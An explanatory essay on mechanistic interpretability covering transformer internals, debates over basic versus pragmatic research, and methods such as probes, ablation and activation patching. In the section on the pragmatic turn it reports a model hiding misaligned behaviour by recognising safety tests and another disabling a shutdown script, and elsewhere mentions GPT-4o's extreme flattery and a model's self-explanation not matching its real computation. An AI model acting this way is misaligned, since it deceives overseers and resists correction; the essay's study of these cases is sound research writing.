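# Understanding trained neural networks as a basic science, and what it could tell us about the mind

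## What is inside a trained neural network, and why do its makers not understand it?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sums, such as setting every negative number to zero. The results go to the next layer. The multipliers are the network's *weights*. They stay fixed once training ends, and storing a model means storing a file of weights. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output, so they differ from input to input.

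Large language models, the networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, take text as input and produce a probability for every word or word fragment (a *token*) that could come next. A separate algorithm, rather than a person, sets their weights. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the makers start with random weights and have the network predict the next word of a text trillions of times. After each prediction, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more probable.

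That algorithm is a form of gradient descent. It scores each prediction with a *loss*, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next: a probability of 0.20 costs 1.61, and a probability of 0.25 costs 1.39. Calculus then gives, for each weight separately, the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew a tiny bit. Every weight takes a small step downhill:

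new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

Chat assistants are trained further on example answers and on ratings, and this training also adjusts their weights. The rule for adjusting the weights contains nothing about grammar, arithmetic or calendars, and why it produces mechanisms for all of them is a large, separate question.

### One sentence through a transformer

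Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, a network design from 2017. One way to see how a transformer works is to follow a short question through it, such as "What month is six months after August?" In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this with questions of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta with about eight billion weights.

The program first cuts the text into tokens. Common words usually make one token each and rarer ones break up; Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Explainer*, give the example of "empowers", which GPT-2 receives as "em" and "powers". Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama's case. This vector is the start of the *residual stream*, the running vector, one per token, that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework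 for Transformer Circuits*, stress that the stream does no processing of its own. At any depth it is just the token's original vector plus everything that the layers so far have added:

vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes three smaller vectors from every token's stream: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current token's query with that token's own key and the keys of earlier tokens. The more closely a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the head adds to the current token's stream. The head can't use later tokens, because the network has to predict them.

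The feed-forward part (or MLP, for "multi-layer perceptron") processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a set of weights to get a longer list of numbers, the neurons, applies the curve or cut-off to each one, and multiplies the result by a second set of weights to return it to the size of the stream.

In the August question, the stream at the token "August" carries the month. By layer 15 of 32, attention has copied the "six" to the last token of the prompt. The month also arrives there before the feed-forward part of layer 18, which combines the two. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in that part, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, that treat August as 8 and compute 6 + 8 = 14. Later layers turn 14 into February.

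At the end, one more multiplication converts the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

Feucht and colleagues could not get this explanation directly from the weights, so they tested it by changing the network's activations. They ran the network on "six months after October", copied the part of the activations that seemed to represent the month, and wrote it over the matching part in a run on "two months after April". They predicted that the network would now output December, which is two months after October. Swaps of this kind had the predicted effect in more than 95% of cases when made just before the feed-forward step in layer 18.

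### The recipe and the chemistry

Engineers can explain each line of the code that trains a neural network, but they cannot derive the finished network's behaviour from that code. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist and linguist at Brown University, used a comparison to baking to explain how people can build these systems without understanding them, in Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?* (May 2025). A cook can know every step of a recipe, and roughly what happens without the baking soda or with mashed banana instead of eggs, without knowing the chemistry that makes the cake come out exactly as it does.

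Unlike a cook, who cannot inspect every molecule, anyone with the weights can read every number in the network, at every step, without error. Quanta Magazine likens this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron, and adds that the numbers still "don't add up to an explanation". *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) defines a "black box" as any network whose operations people cannot interpret by inspecting it, including networks whose weights are public.

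Researchers mainly lack a description, much shorter than the network itself, that would let them predict what the network will do with a new input and explain why it fails. Running the network shows exactly what it will do, but Pavlick says this is often the only way to find out.

Llama's calendar mistakes illustrate the difference between recording a network's activity and understanding it. The model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, and a complete record of its activations would document the failure exactly but leave open which step went wrong. Feucht and colleagues moved activations from month questions into plain addition problems, where the network outputs a number. Even for questions that Llama had answered incorrectly, it output the correct sum (here 10 + 20 = 30) in 63% of the interventions. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the large number back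 into a month.

### Why not ask the model?

Pavlick points out that when a chatbot explains how it reached an answer, it is still doing next-token prediction. It produces the kind of text that tends to follow a question like "why did you say that?", and nothing in the training procedure ties this text to the activations that produced the earlier answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, computes 36 + 59. They found two paths running in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the answer, near 92. The other deals only with last digits, and works like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they yield 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying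 the 1 and adding the tens. But when the researchers traced the answer again with that question in the prompt, they found the same two paths.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. It learned to add through whatever weight changes improved its predictions, and nothing required its explanation to match its method.

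The tracing is also limited, because it works on a simplified stand-in for the network, which the researchers check with interventions on the real one. They estimate that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Models' accounts of themselves are not always wrong, either. Pavlick reports that her group has compared such explanations with models' behaviour, and that she was surprised by how consistent they were. A model's self-report is best treated as another piece of behaviour, and somebody has to check whether it matches the mechanism.

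### Marr's three levels

Everyone in the last example agrees that 36 + 59 is 95, but they disagree about how the answer came about. Cognitive science has a standard vocabulary for separating these questions. David Marr, a computational neuroscientist, argued in 1982 that one can study any information-processing system at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to language models.

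The *computational* level concerns what problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. Marr used the example of a cash register. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order their items are rung up in, and expectations like this amount to the laws of arithmetic. We can therefore tell, without opening the register, that it computes addition.

The *algorithmic* level concerns how the system represents the numbers and what steps it performs on them. Schoolchildren use decimal digits and carrying, while Claude 3.5 Haiku combines the answer's rough size with its last digit. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a stranger method in GPT-J, an older open model with six billion weights. GPT-J represents each number as a position on a straight line and on several circles, which complete a full turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. To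 add two numbers, it in effect adds their angles. On the circle of ten, 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. These angles sum to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 4. The answer therefore ends in 4, and the circle of a hundred and the straight line show that it is 14 rather than 4 or 24.

The *implementation* level concerns the parts that carry out the steps. These are gears in an old cash register, nerve cells in a child, and particular weights, neurons and attention heads in a network. When GPT-J adds two numbers, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring both numbers to the last token, the feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 build the sum, and the feed-forward parts of layers 19 to 27 turn the sum into output scores.

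A finding at one level leaves much open at the others, so three adders with the same job can work in three ways. *Addition* only approximately describes what GPT-J computes, since it got 80.5% of 10,000 sums right. The algorithm is also disputed. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves cite work by Nikankin and colleagues, who hold that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb in individual neurons rather than a single algorithm.

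With language models, even the computational level takes some care, because they were trained to predict the next token rather than to add, and this affects how they perform other tasks. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A system built only to count would not show this gap. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) argues that understanding a network ultimately requires all three levels, though a single study may not be able to cover them all.

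### Doing, representing, computing

Marr's middle level combines representations and algorithms. For trained networks it helps to separate them, as Davies and Khakzar do, which gives three questions to ask about any ability: what the network does, what it represents, and how it computes. Evidence about one is easy to mistake for evidence about another, as the calendar questions show.

Testing Llama-3.1-8B's outputs on different inputs shows what it does. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports results for questions that ask which month comes a given number of months after another. The model answers every question correctly when the starting month's number and the number of months added sum to 12 or less. When the sums run up to 96, it answers only 36.3% of questions correctly overall. Testing only sums up to 12 would therefore have suggested an ability that the model mostly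 lacks.

The network's activations at a month's token arrange the twelve months in a circle, with December next to January. But the network doesn't find the month six months after August by moving halfway round this circle. It adds using circles for ordinary numbers, much like GPT-J's. At the last token, where the adding happens, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle of months until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 had combined the inputs. When they moved activations from "6 + 8 =" into month questions, the network tended to output February, the fourteenth month counting from January, about as often as it answers comparable month questions correctly on its own.

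But the researchers could change Llama's answers through the number circles alone only by pushing the activations to ten times their natural strength. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language companion piece from the company where several of the researchers work, calls this account "compelling, but incomplete" for that reason.

The study of what happens inside trained networks is called *mechanistic interpretability*, and the word "mechanistic" causes confusion. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term around 2020 to distinguish his work from the dominant approach to image networks, which highlighted the pixels that mattered most to an output. Elhage and colleagues later described the aim as reverse engineering, like recovering readable source code from a compiled program. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe find that researchers now use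 "mechanistic" in two technical senses and two others that have more to do with which community a paper comes from.

In the narrow sense, research is mechanistic only if it identifies which intermediate activations in the network cause later ones and, through them, the output. The swaps between October and April meet that standard. In the broad sense, any description of a network's insides counts, so the observation that months lie on a circle would qualify on its own. Researchers use both senses, often without saying which. A few researchers want a still stricter standard, a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would exclude most of the early work that made the term popular.

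## Why build a basic science of neural networks?

Researchers who want to explain a neural network can start from the people who use it or from the network itself. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, starts from a family doctor who uses an AI system to help with a diagnosis. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi treat any such use as secondary and start from the network, asking how trained networks handle inputs that were not in their training data.

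Applied researchers work on a problem somebody has, and they can stop once it is fixed. Basic researchers look for concepts, laws and explanations that should hold for many networks, including ones nobody has trained yet. The same experiment can serve both kinds of research, but someone who only wanted to fix Llama's mistakes with months could connect it to a calendar program. A basic researcher would still want to know why Llama adds months using its circles for ordinary numbers, and whether other networks do the same.

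### Engines before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769. The theory came later. In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, asked how much work anyone could ever get out of heat, and around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) built thermodynamics on his answer. Carnot ignored the pistons and valves. His limit depends only on two temperatures, counted from absolute zero, and it holds for steam, air or any other working substance. In modern form:

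highest possible efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

An engine that takes in heat at 100 °C (373 kelvin) and gives it off at 20 °C (293 kelvin) can turn at most 21% of that heat into work. To get more, an engineer has to change the temperatures, because redesigning the valves can't raise that limit.

Supporters of a basic science of networks think that AI is still at Watt's stage. In *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, tells a similar story about glass. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were selling spectacles, and in 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. A year later Galileo ground better lenses from Murano glass and showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use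 to see, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity was not idle, since he had long been working on the major questions of his time, and Bau added a passage about Copernicus.

These precedents show that a technology can work for a century before anyone has a theory of it, so the lack of a good theory of neural networks today is weak evidence that none exists, though the precedents don't show that one does. Engineers also greatly improved the steam engine without thermodynamics, which weakens any claim that AI will stall without a theory. And people choose such examples with hindsight, while nobody keeps a list of the fields that stayed irrelevant. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, points out in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that people once considered theoretical physics, number theory and information theory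 irrelevant.

### Experiments that brains do not allow

A better reason to study networks is that they are easy to experiment on. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau says that neuroscientists can need five years to study a handful of neurons in mice, while a computer scientist can look at billions of neural signals within minutes. He is most excited about being able to change those signals. Suppose researchers have found how a medical model represents whether a patient is male or female. They can change only that representation, leave ten megabytes of medical history untouched, and see whether the advice changes, which nobody can do with a doctor.

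Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a "strange science" because its researchers start with the complete mathematics of a network and must experiment to understand it, whereas physicists observe the world and look for mathematics that describes it.

Potts argues that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. But nobody designed the mechanisms inside a trained network, and complete access to its parts doesn't guarantee clean experiments. Networks show *self-repair*, meaning that when researchers disable one part, others can make up some of the loss, so the output changes less than it would if only that part's contribution were lost. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind list this among the obstacles to full understanding in *A Pragmatic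 Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

### Taking "know" and "understand" apart

Basic research might also improve the questions researchers ask. In Quanta Magazine's *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?*, Ellie Pavlick argues that the yes-or-no question of whether a model has meaning leads to a dispute over words. She would rather give a precise account of some behaviour and let others test it, whatever they call the behaviour.

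Her group's work on colour is an example. Computers store colours as codes for amounts of red, green and blue, and a language model could have memorised these codes from its training text. So the researchers rotated them all, pairing the word "yellow" with the code for green and so on. When they asked for the code of another colour, the model gave the correctly rotated one. It had learned how colours relate to one another, although it has never seen any. Whether it "knows" colours depends on whether the questioner means knowing these relations or having seen colours.

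"Self-knowledge" also seems to cover more than one ability. In the Persuasion interview, Bau describes how his student David Atkinson trained models on about a hundred examples of an invented person's ice-cream choices, covering flavour, size, type of cone and so on. When Atkinson asked for numerical ratings, large models could report that this person valued chocolate at, say, 99 out of 100, though the training examples contained only choices. Smaller models were worse at this. Yet several labs have largely failed to get networks to read out their own individual neurons. The ice-cream work is preliminary, but it separates the ability to report learned preferences from the ability to read out neurons, both of which could be called "introspection".

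Precision of this kind won't end every argument. Someone who thinks you can't know about apples without having bitten one won't change their mind because of a pattern of activations. But they and Pavlick can at least agree on what the model does and how, and then see where they still disagree.

### Do engineering and safety need it?

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks it is worth understanding how neural networks work. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares two ways of finding a bug in a program. A programmer can add commands that print a few values, run the program, guess the cause, and repeat. Or the programmer can use a debugger, which shows the program's inner state directly, and discover several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI systems to look very different from today's, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without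 warning. Someone who knows why it works has some idea of which changes would break it.

Potts adds cases in which analysis has already improved models. Researchers discovered *induction heads*, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. This discovery led to better versions of a rival to the transformer. Others studied how transformers keep track of word order, found that numbering the positions had limits, and devised schemes that helped today's models read very long texts. These cases are good support for looking inside networks, but weaker evidence for basic science in particular, because Potts defines "interpretability" broadly enough to include ordinary engineering troubleshooting.

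Potts concedes a lot on safety. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it with further training and new instructions. As far as the public knows, no discovery about the model's mechanisms played a part. Potts says that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for when such tests fail. That seems about right for 2025, when general knowledge of neural networks was an investment against future problems and its backers couldn't yet point to a clear safety success.

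### What kind of explanation?

A science also needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a case in which Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task. Both teams' explanations appeared valid, but they described contradictory mechanisms.

Their account begins with four conditions that any explanation in mechanistic interpretability must meet:

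- *Model-level*: it explains the network, and not the separate program that picks a token from the network's probabilities.
- *Ontic*: it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: it gives a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect, where a correlation or a general law alone would not do.
- *Falsifiable*: it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

Claude said it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59. This explanation fails the second condition because researchers found no such step in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would say that it has *behavioural faithfulness*, because its outputs match the model's, but not *explanatory faithfulness*, which requires its intermediate steps to match the network's activations layer by layer.

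Several explanations may meet all four conditions. To choose among them, the pair collect "virtues" from the philosophy of science, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They define most of these virtues mathematically.

| Virtue | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probability of the existing data, if the explanation is true |
| Fruitfulness | The probability of new data, which nobody had when forming the explanation |
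| Precision | The expected log-probability of possible data: high if the explanation rules a lot out |
| Co-explanation | log (probability of all the data together ÷ product of the probabilities of each item alone) |
| Unification | The average of co-explanation over the data that might turn up |
| Simplicity | Fewer entities, a shorter description in bits, or a shorter program that generates the explanation |
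| Hard to vary | No small edit raises log (accuracy) − complexity |
| Lawfulness | Appeal to general laws or universal principles |

Co-explanation is the least familiar. Suppose a theory gives each of two observations a probability of 0.5. It gives the pair a probability of 0.25 if it treats them as unrelated, but 0.5 if it traces both to one mechanism, so that they must occur together or not at all. The ratio of 0.5 to 0.25 is 2, and the theory gets credit for connecting the observations.

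The "hard to vary" criterion penalises theories that are patched with exceptions. For example, GPT-J got about a fifth of its sums wrong, and a theory of how it adds could account for these errors by listing every wrong sum as an exception. The theory would become more accurate on those sums but also more complex, and the list would predict nothing about a sum that nobody had tried.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that exact definitions will make comparisons more objective. This will be hard in practice, because explanations in plain words rarely assign probabilities and no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. The framework is more useful as a checklist. When they applied it to four families of methods, they found that researchers often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and lawfulness. The approach that did well was *compact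 proofs*, in which researchers turn an explanation into a formal proof about how well the network performs, so that a better explanation gives a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee.

All this depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. They say that without it mechanistic interpretability is hopeless.

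### Are networks too complex to explain?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott reject that conjecture in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They see neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the interesting behaviour belongs to the whole. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. People can't explain many of their own choices, such as why they took one parking space over the next.

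Their most specific argument is about compression. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short description captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Researchers can shorten the description by keeping only the main patterns, but then they lose the rare cases, where dangerous failures often occur.

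Hendrycks and Hiscott also review the track record and conclude that returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image network, barely changed in one test when researchers randomized some of the network's layers. A neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months on a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

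*The limited upside of interpretability* makes the related argument that an AI agent in a rich environment may be *computationally irreducible*, meaning that there is no faster way to find out what it will do than to run it.

The complexity argument doesn't rule out a basic science of neural networks. A gas has far more molecules than anyone can track, yet thermodynamics describes it with a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Complexity is a reason to look for higher-level concepts, as Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend. They oppose building up from the smallest parts and favour *representation engineering*, which Hendrycks helped to develop and which studies and changes patterns across many neurons at once. Researchers could pursue that as basic science too.

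The compression argument holds only if one explanation must cover the whole model. Much of a language model's file presumably stores particular facts, and a science of networks doesn't have to list them, just as a theory of evolution doesn't have to list every beetle species. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because even the short account of Llama's month arithmetic leaves out part of the computation.

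Researchers found several of these failures by testing their own methods, which is how a young science should work. The field should also eventually produce methods that pass such tests.

### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Nanda's team at DeepMind announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. The change was significant because the team had spent years on that ambitious goal. It now works on problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) turns out well. The team tests its work on *proxy tasks*, measurable problems in today's models that stand in for problems in future models. It tries the simplest method first, and when it explores out of curiosity, it aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working.

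Their experience with sparse autoencoders explains much of this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction means something. For much of 2024, the team judged these tools largely by how closely the rewritten activations matched the originals. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much a better score mattered. The team learned more from testing predictions that could fail. They had expected classifiers built on these directions to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly wrong. Sparse autoencoders were still useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for.

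Two other cases encouraged them. Anthropic's safety tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed a direction in the activations associated with being tested, subtracted it, and found misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 8%. The team understood very little of what was happening inside the model, and a direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked better than anything from sparse autoencoders. In the second case, DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Nanda and colleagues read its written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction came first, and clarified the prompt. It then always complied, and they never needed to examine the model's internals.

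This argument is strong on how researchers should check their progress, but weaker on what they should study. Nanda and colleagues accept that a proxy task can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do, so the swap of October for April in Llama qualifies. They also want some of the field's research to be driven by curiosity, though they say they disagree among themselves about how much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness on a practical task as one kind of fruitfulness, so part of the dispute is about how much weight to give fruitfulness relative to simplicity and lawfulness.

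The main disagreement is about how soon research should produce results. The DeepMind team wants them within about ten years, preferably two to five, and writes that "basic science without clear milestones feels like fumbling in the dark". In the comments on the post, a reader named Richard asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. Someone replied that nearly all progress comes in small steps anyway.

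### Replies, and the dispute in 2026

Gao replied within days, agreeing that a field needs feedback but arguing that the ambitious project has it. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, or over 1,500 channels at 64 per head, to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. Gao reports that his team can now explain similarly complex behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They did this in new models that they had trained to be easy to understand, which is different from explaining an existing model. He also admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far.

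A commenter asked Bau what "full understanding" could mean, since no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. If the aim is only to answer particular questions more reliably, the commenter saw little difference from the pragmatic approach. Bau defended curiosity in his reply without denying the urgency. He thinks that work on catching deceptive models matters, but less than helping people understand what AI systems have learned.

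Since then, the camps have combined their ideas more than they have changed each other's minds. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each side gets something important right and misses something. The Oxford *Automated interp Research Agenda* considers letting users question and edit models in ordinary language, but also calls for deeper checks on the mechanisms because models' own explanations are unreliable. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* grants that DeepMind's approach is appealing but calls it "quietly broken".

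Basic work has also continued. Some researchers have proposed a *learning mechanics*, a mathematical theory of training modelled on physics, and others argued in 2026 over how readable single neurons are. One post that links to Gao's essay reports on a workshop about statistical physics for ambitious interpretability. Another presents a collection of networks, each with fewer than 1,500 weights, that nobody had yet interpreted.

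### Evidence that could move either side

Those tiny networks are a fair test of Explanatory Optimism. If researchers can't fully explain one with 1,500 weights after a serious effort, they will have good reason to doubt that view long before they reach a trillion weights. If they can, they should next measure how the length of an adequate explanation grows with the size of the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott should expect it to grow about as fast as the model does, while Gao should expect the same motifs to recur, so that each larger network takes less new explaining than the last.

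Gao proposes a demanding test of an explanation's quality, which replaces a network's activations with the values the explanation predicts and checks whether the network still performs as well. Steady gains on this test in ordinary models would favour the ambitious side, while a performance gap that persists despite sustained effort would favour the sceptics. Nanda and colleagues already see such a gap in sparse autoencoders, whose errors show no sign of going away.

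The ambitious side's case would gain most if a general principle correctly predicted something about a network nobody had yet examined, especially if the prediction exposed a failure that behavioural tests had missed. The pragmatists acknowledge that their method has its own risk. A lie detector can do very well on a proxy task by catching models that write "I should lie now", and still miss a model that deceives strategically. If tools that pass today's tasks keep failing on each new generation of models, the case for slower, more general work will look much stronger.

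## How can researchers tell what a network represents and what it uses?

When Feucht and colleagues swapped October for April in Llama's activations, the answer changed as they had predicted. This is good evidence that Llama uses those activations, but many claims about networks have weaker support. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) separates methods that only observe a network from methods that change something in it and record the effect. Observation can show that the activations contain some piece of information. To show that later layers use it, researchers have to intervene. To show that the network follows a particular algorithm, they need many interventions whose results match what that algorithm would produce.

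Researchers also differ in where they start. Some break a network into parts and ask what each part does, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls *reverse engineering*. In *concept-based* work, researchers start from a concept, such as "noun" or "capital city", and look for parts that correspond to it.

### Probes

The usual concept-based tool is the *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. Suppose they want to know whether the sixth layer represents which words are nouns. They run the network on a few hundred sentences, save the vector at each word, and label each word as a noun or not. Then they fit a weighted sum:

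probe score = w₁ × activation 1 + w₂ × activation 2 + … + constant

The probe classifies a word as a noun if its score is above zero. Fitting the probe changes only the probe's weights. If the probe also does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about nouns in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Attention heads and feed-forward parts also begin with weighted sums, so they could extract the same information, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether they do.

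The residual stream can contain information that the network doesn't use. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, and the token's original vector already separates most nouns from most verbs. A probe may therefore still distinguish nouns from verbs twenty layers later, when the network no longer uses that information.

Probes also pick up correlations. A probe trained to recognise capital cities might really respond to large cities, and Sharkey and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. A powerful probe can also compute the answer itself. Suppose the task is to find the month six months after August. If the activations contain "six" and "August", a probe with several layers could learn to output February, even for a network that can't add. A probe that only takes a weighted sum of the activations is much less able to do this, but it misses information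 that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) report in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers debated how complex a probe should be without settling the question.

Researchers can observe a structure in a network's activations that the network doesn't use for a given task. For example, Llama's activations arrange the months in a circle, but Llama doesn't use this circle to add months.

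### Ablation

The simplest intervention is *ablation*, in which researchers remove a part of the network and see what gets worse. To remove it, they replace its output with zero, or with its average over many inputs so that the rest of the network receives something closer to normal. If a model can no longer name capital cities without a certain attention head, that head played some necessary role.

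Even when disabling part of a network shows that the network needs it, it can be hard to tell what that part does. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording demonstrated this problem on a computer chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the 6502, a 1970s processor whose design engineers understand completely, running Donkey Kong and two other video games, and analysed it with standard tools from neuroscience. When they disabled transistors one at a time, some losses stopped one game but not the others. A researcher might naively conclude that the transistors needed only for Donkey Kong were specific to that game. But each transistor performs a small logical step that many different programs can use, and Donkey Kong happened to be the only one of the three games that needed it.

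Ablation can also make an important part look useless. Other parts of the network can compensate for the one removed, which is called self-repair. And if two parts can each do the same job alone, removing only one may not affect the network's output.

### Activation patching

Feucht and colleagues' swap was an example of *activation patching*, a way to test whether part of a network carries a particular piece of information. Researchers start with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of Poland is" (the clean prompt) and "The capital of China is" (the corrupted prompt). They then copy the activations of one part of the network from the clean run into the corrupted run. If this makes the network more likely to answer "Warsaw", that part carried information about the country.

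To measure how far it leans, they can take the network's output score for Warsaw minus its score for Beijing, and compute:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

In an invented example, this difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after the patch. The recovery is (2.5 − (−2)) ÷ (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75, so the patch moved the difference three quarters of the way back to its clean value. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the difference, and 1 means it restored the clean value.

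The effect of patching two parts together doesn't have to equal the sum of their separate effects. A second part might also give 0.75, and patching both might give 0.8. So a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that this part holds three quarters of the network's information about Poland.

What researchers can find with a patch also depends on the prompts they choose. Both of these prompts ask for a capital, so the network's activations for "capital" are probably similar in both, and swapping them would change little. To find where the network represents the question rather than the country, researchers would have to pair "The capital of Poland is" with something like "The language of Poland is".

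### One vector for many capitals

A study of capital cities shows how researchers can combine these methods. Pavlick (2024), in *Large Language Models as Cognitive Models*, describes two ways a model could get from Poland to Warsaw. It might have learned separately, for each country, that a certain city tends to follow a certain combination of words. Or it might have something like a "capital of" function that it applies to any country. Both produce "Warsaw", so you can't tell from the answer alone which one the model uses.

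In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) began by observing GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model with 24 layers. They gave it one example question about a capital, with its answer, and then asked for the capital of Poland. After every layer, they converted the vector at the last token into word scores, as if that layer were the last, a method called *early decoding* or the *logit lens*. The top word was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. The same sequence, first the country and then the answer, appeared on average in models up to the size of BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights.

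This suggested that the feed-forward part of layer 19 turned Poland into Warsaw, so they tested it. They saved the vector that this part adds to the stream, and inserted it while the network was reading the following text:

*table mug free China table mug free China table mug free*

The pattern makes "China" the obvious next word, and nothing in the text relates to capitals. But when the researchers replaced the feed-forward outputs of the last few layers with the vector from the Poland question, the network's top prediction became "Beijing".

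The idea behind this is older than transformers. Earlier programs learned one fixed vector per word, and *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) gives the example Paris − France + Italy = Rome. If every capital lies in roughly the same direction from its country, then one vector can lead from any country to its capital. GPT-2 Medium seems to do something similar in the middle of a much more complicated computation:

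stream at "China" + vector from the Poland question ≈ stream at "Beijing"

The vector raised the correct capital from about 10th place among the network's predictions to about 3rd for countries, and from about 17th to about 4th for US states. It succeeded in the Beijing example, but it put the right capital first for only 21.3% of countries. The equivalent figure was 53.5% for a vector that capitalises words and 7.8% for one that puts verbs in the past tense. In about 37% of the country cases, the capital-city vector had no real effect, which Merullo and colleagues attribute to the model's weak knowledge of rarely mentioned countries. Sometimes it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

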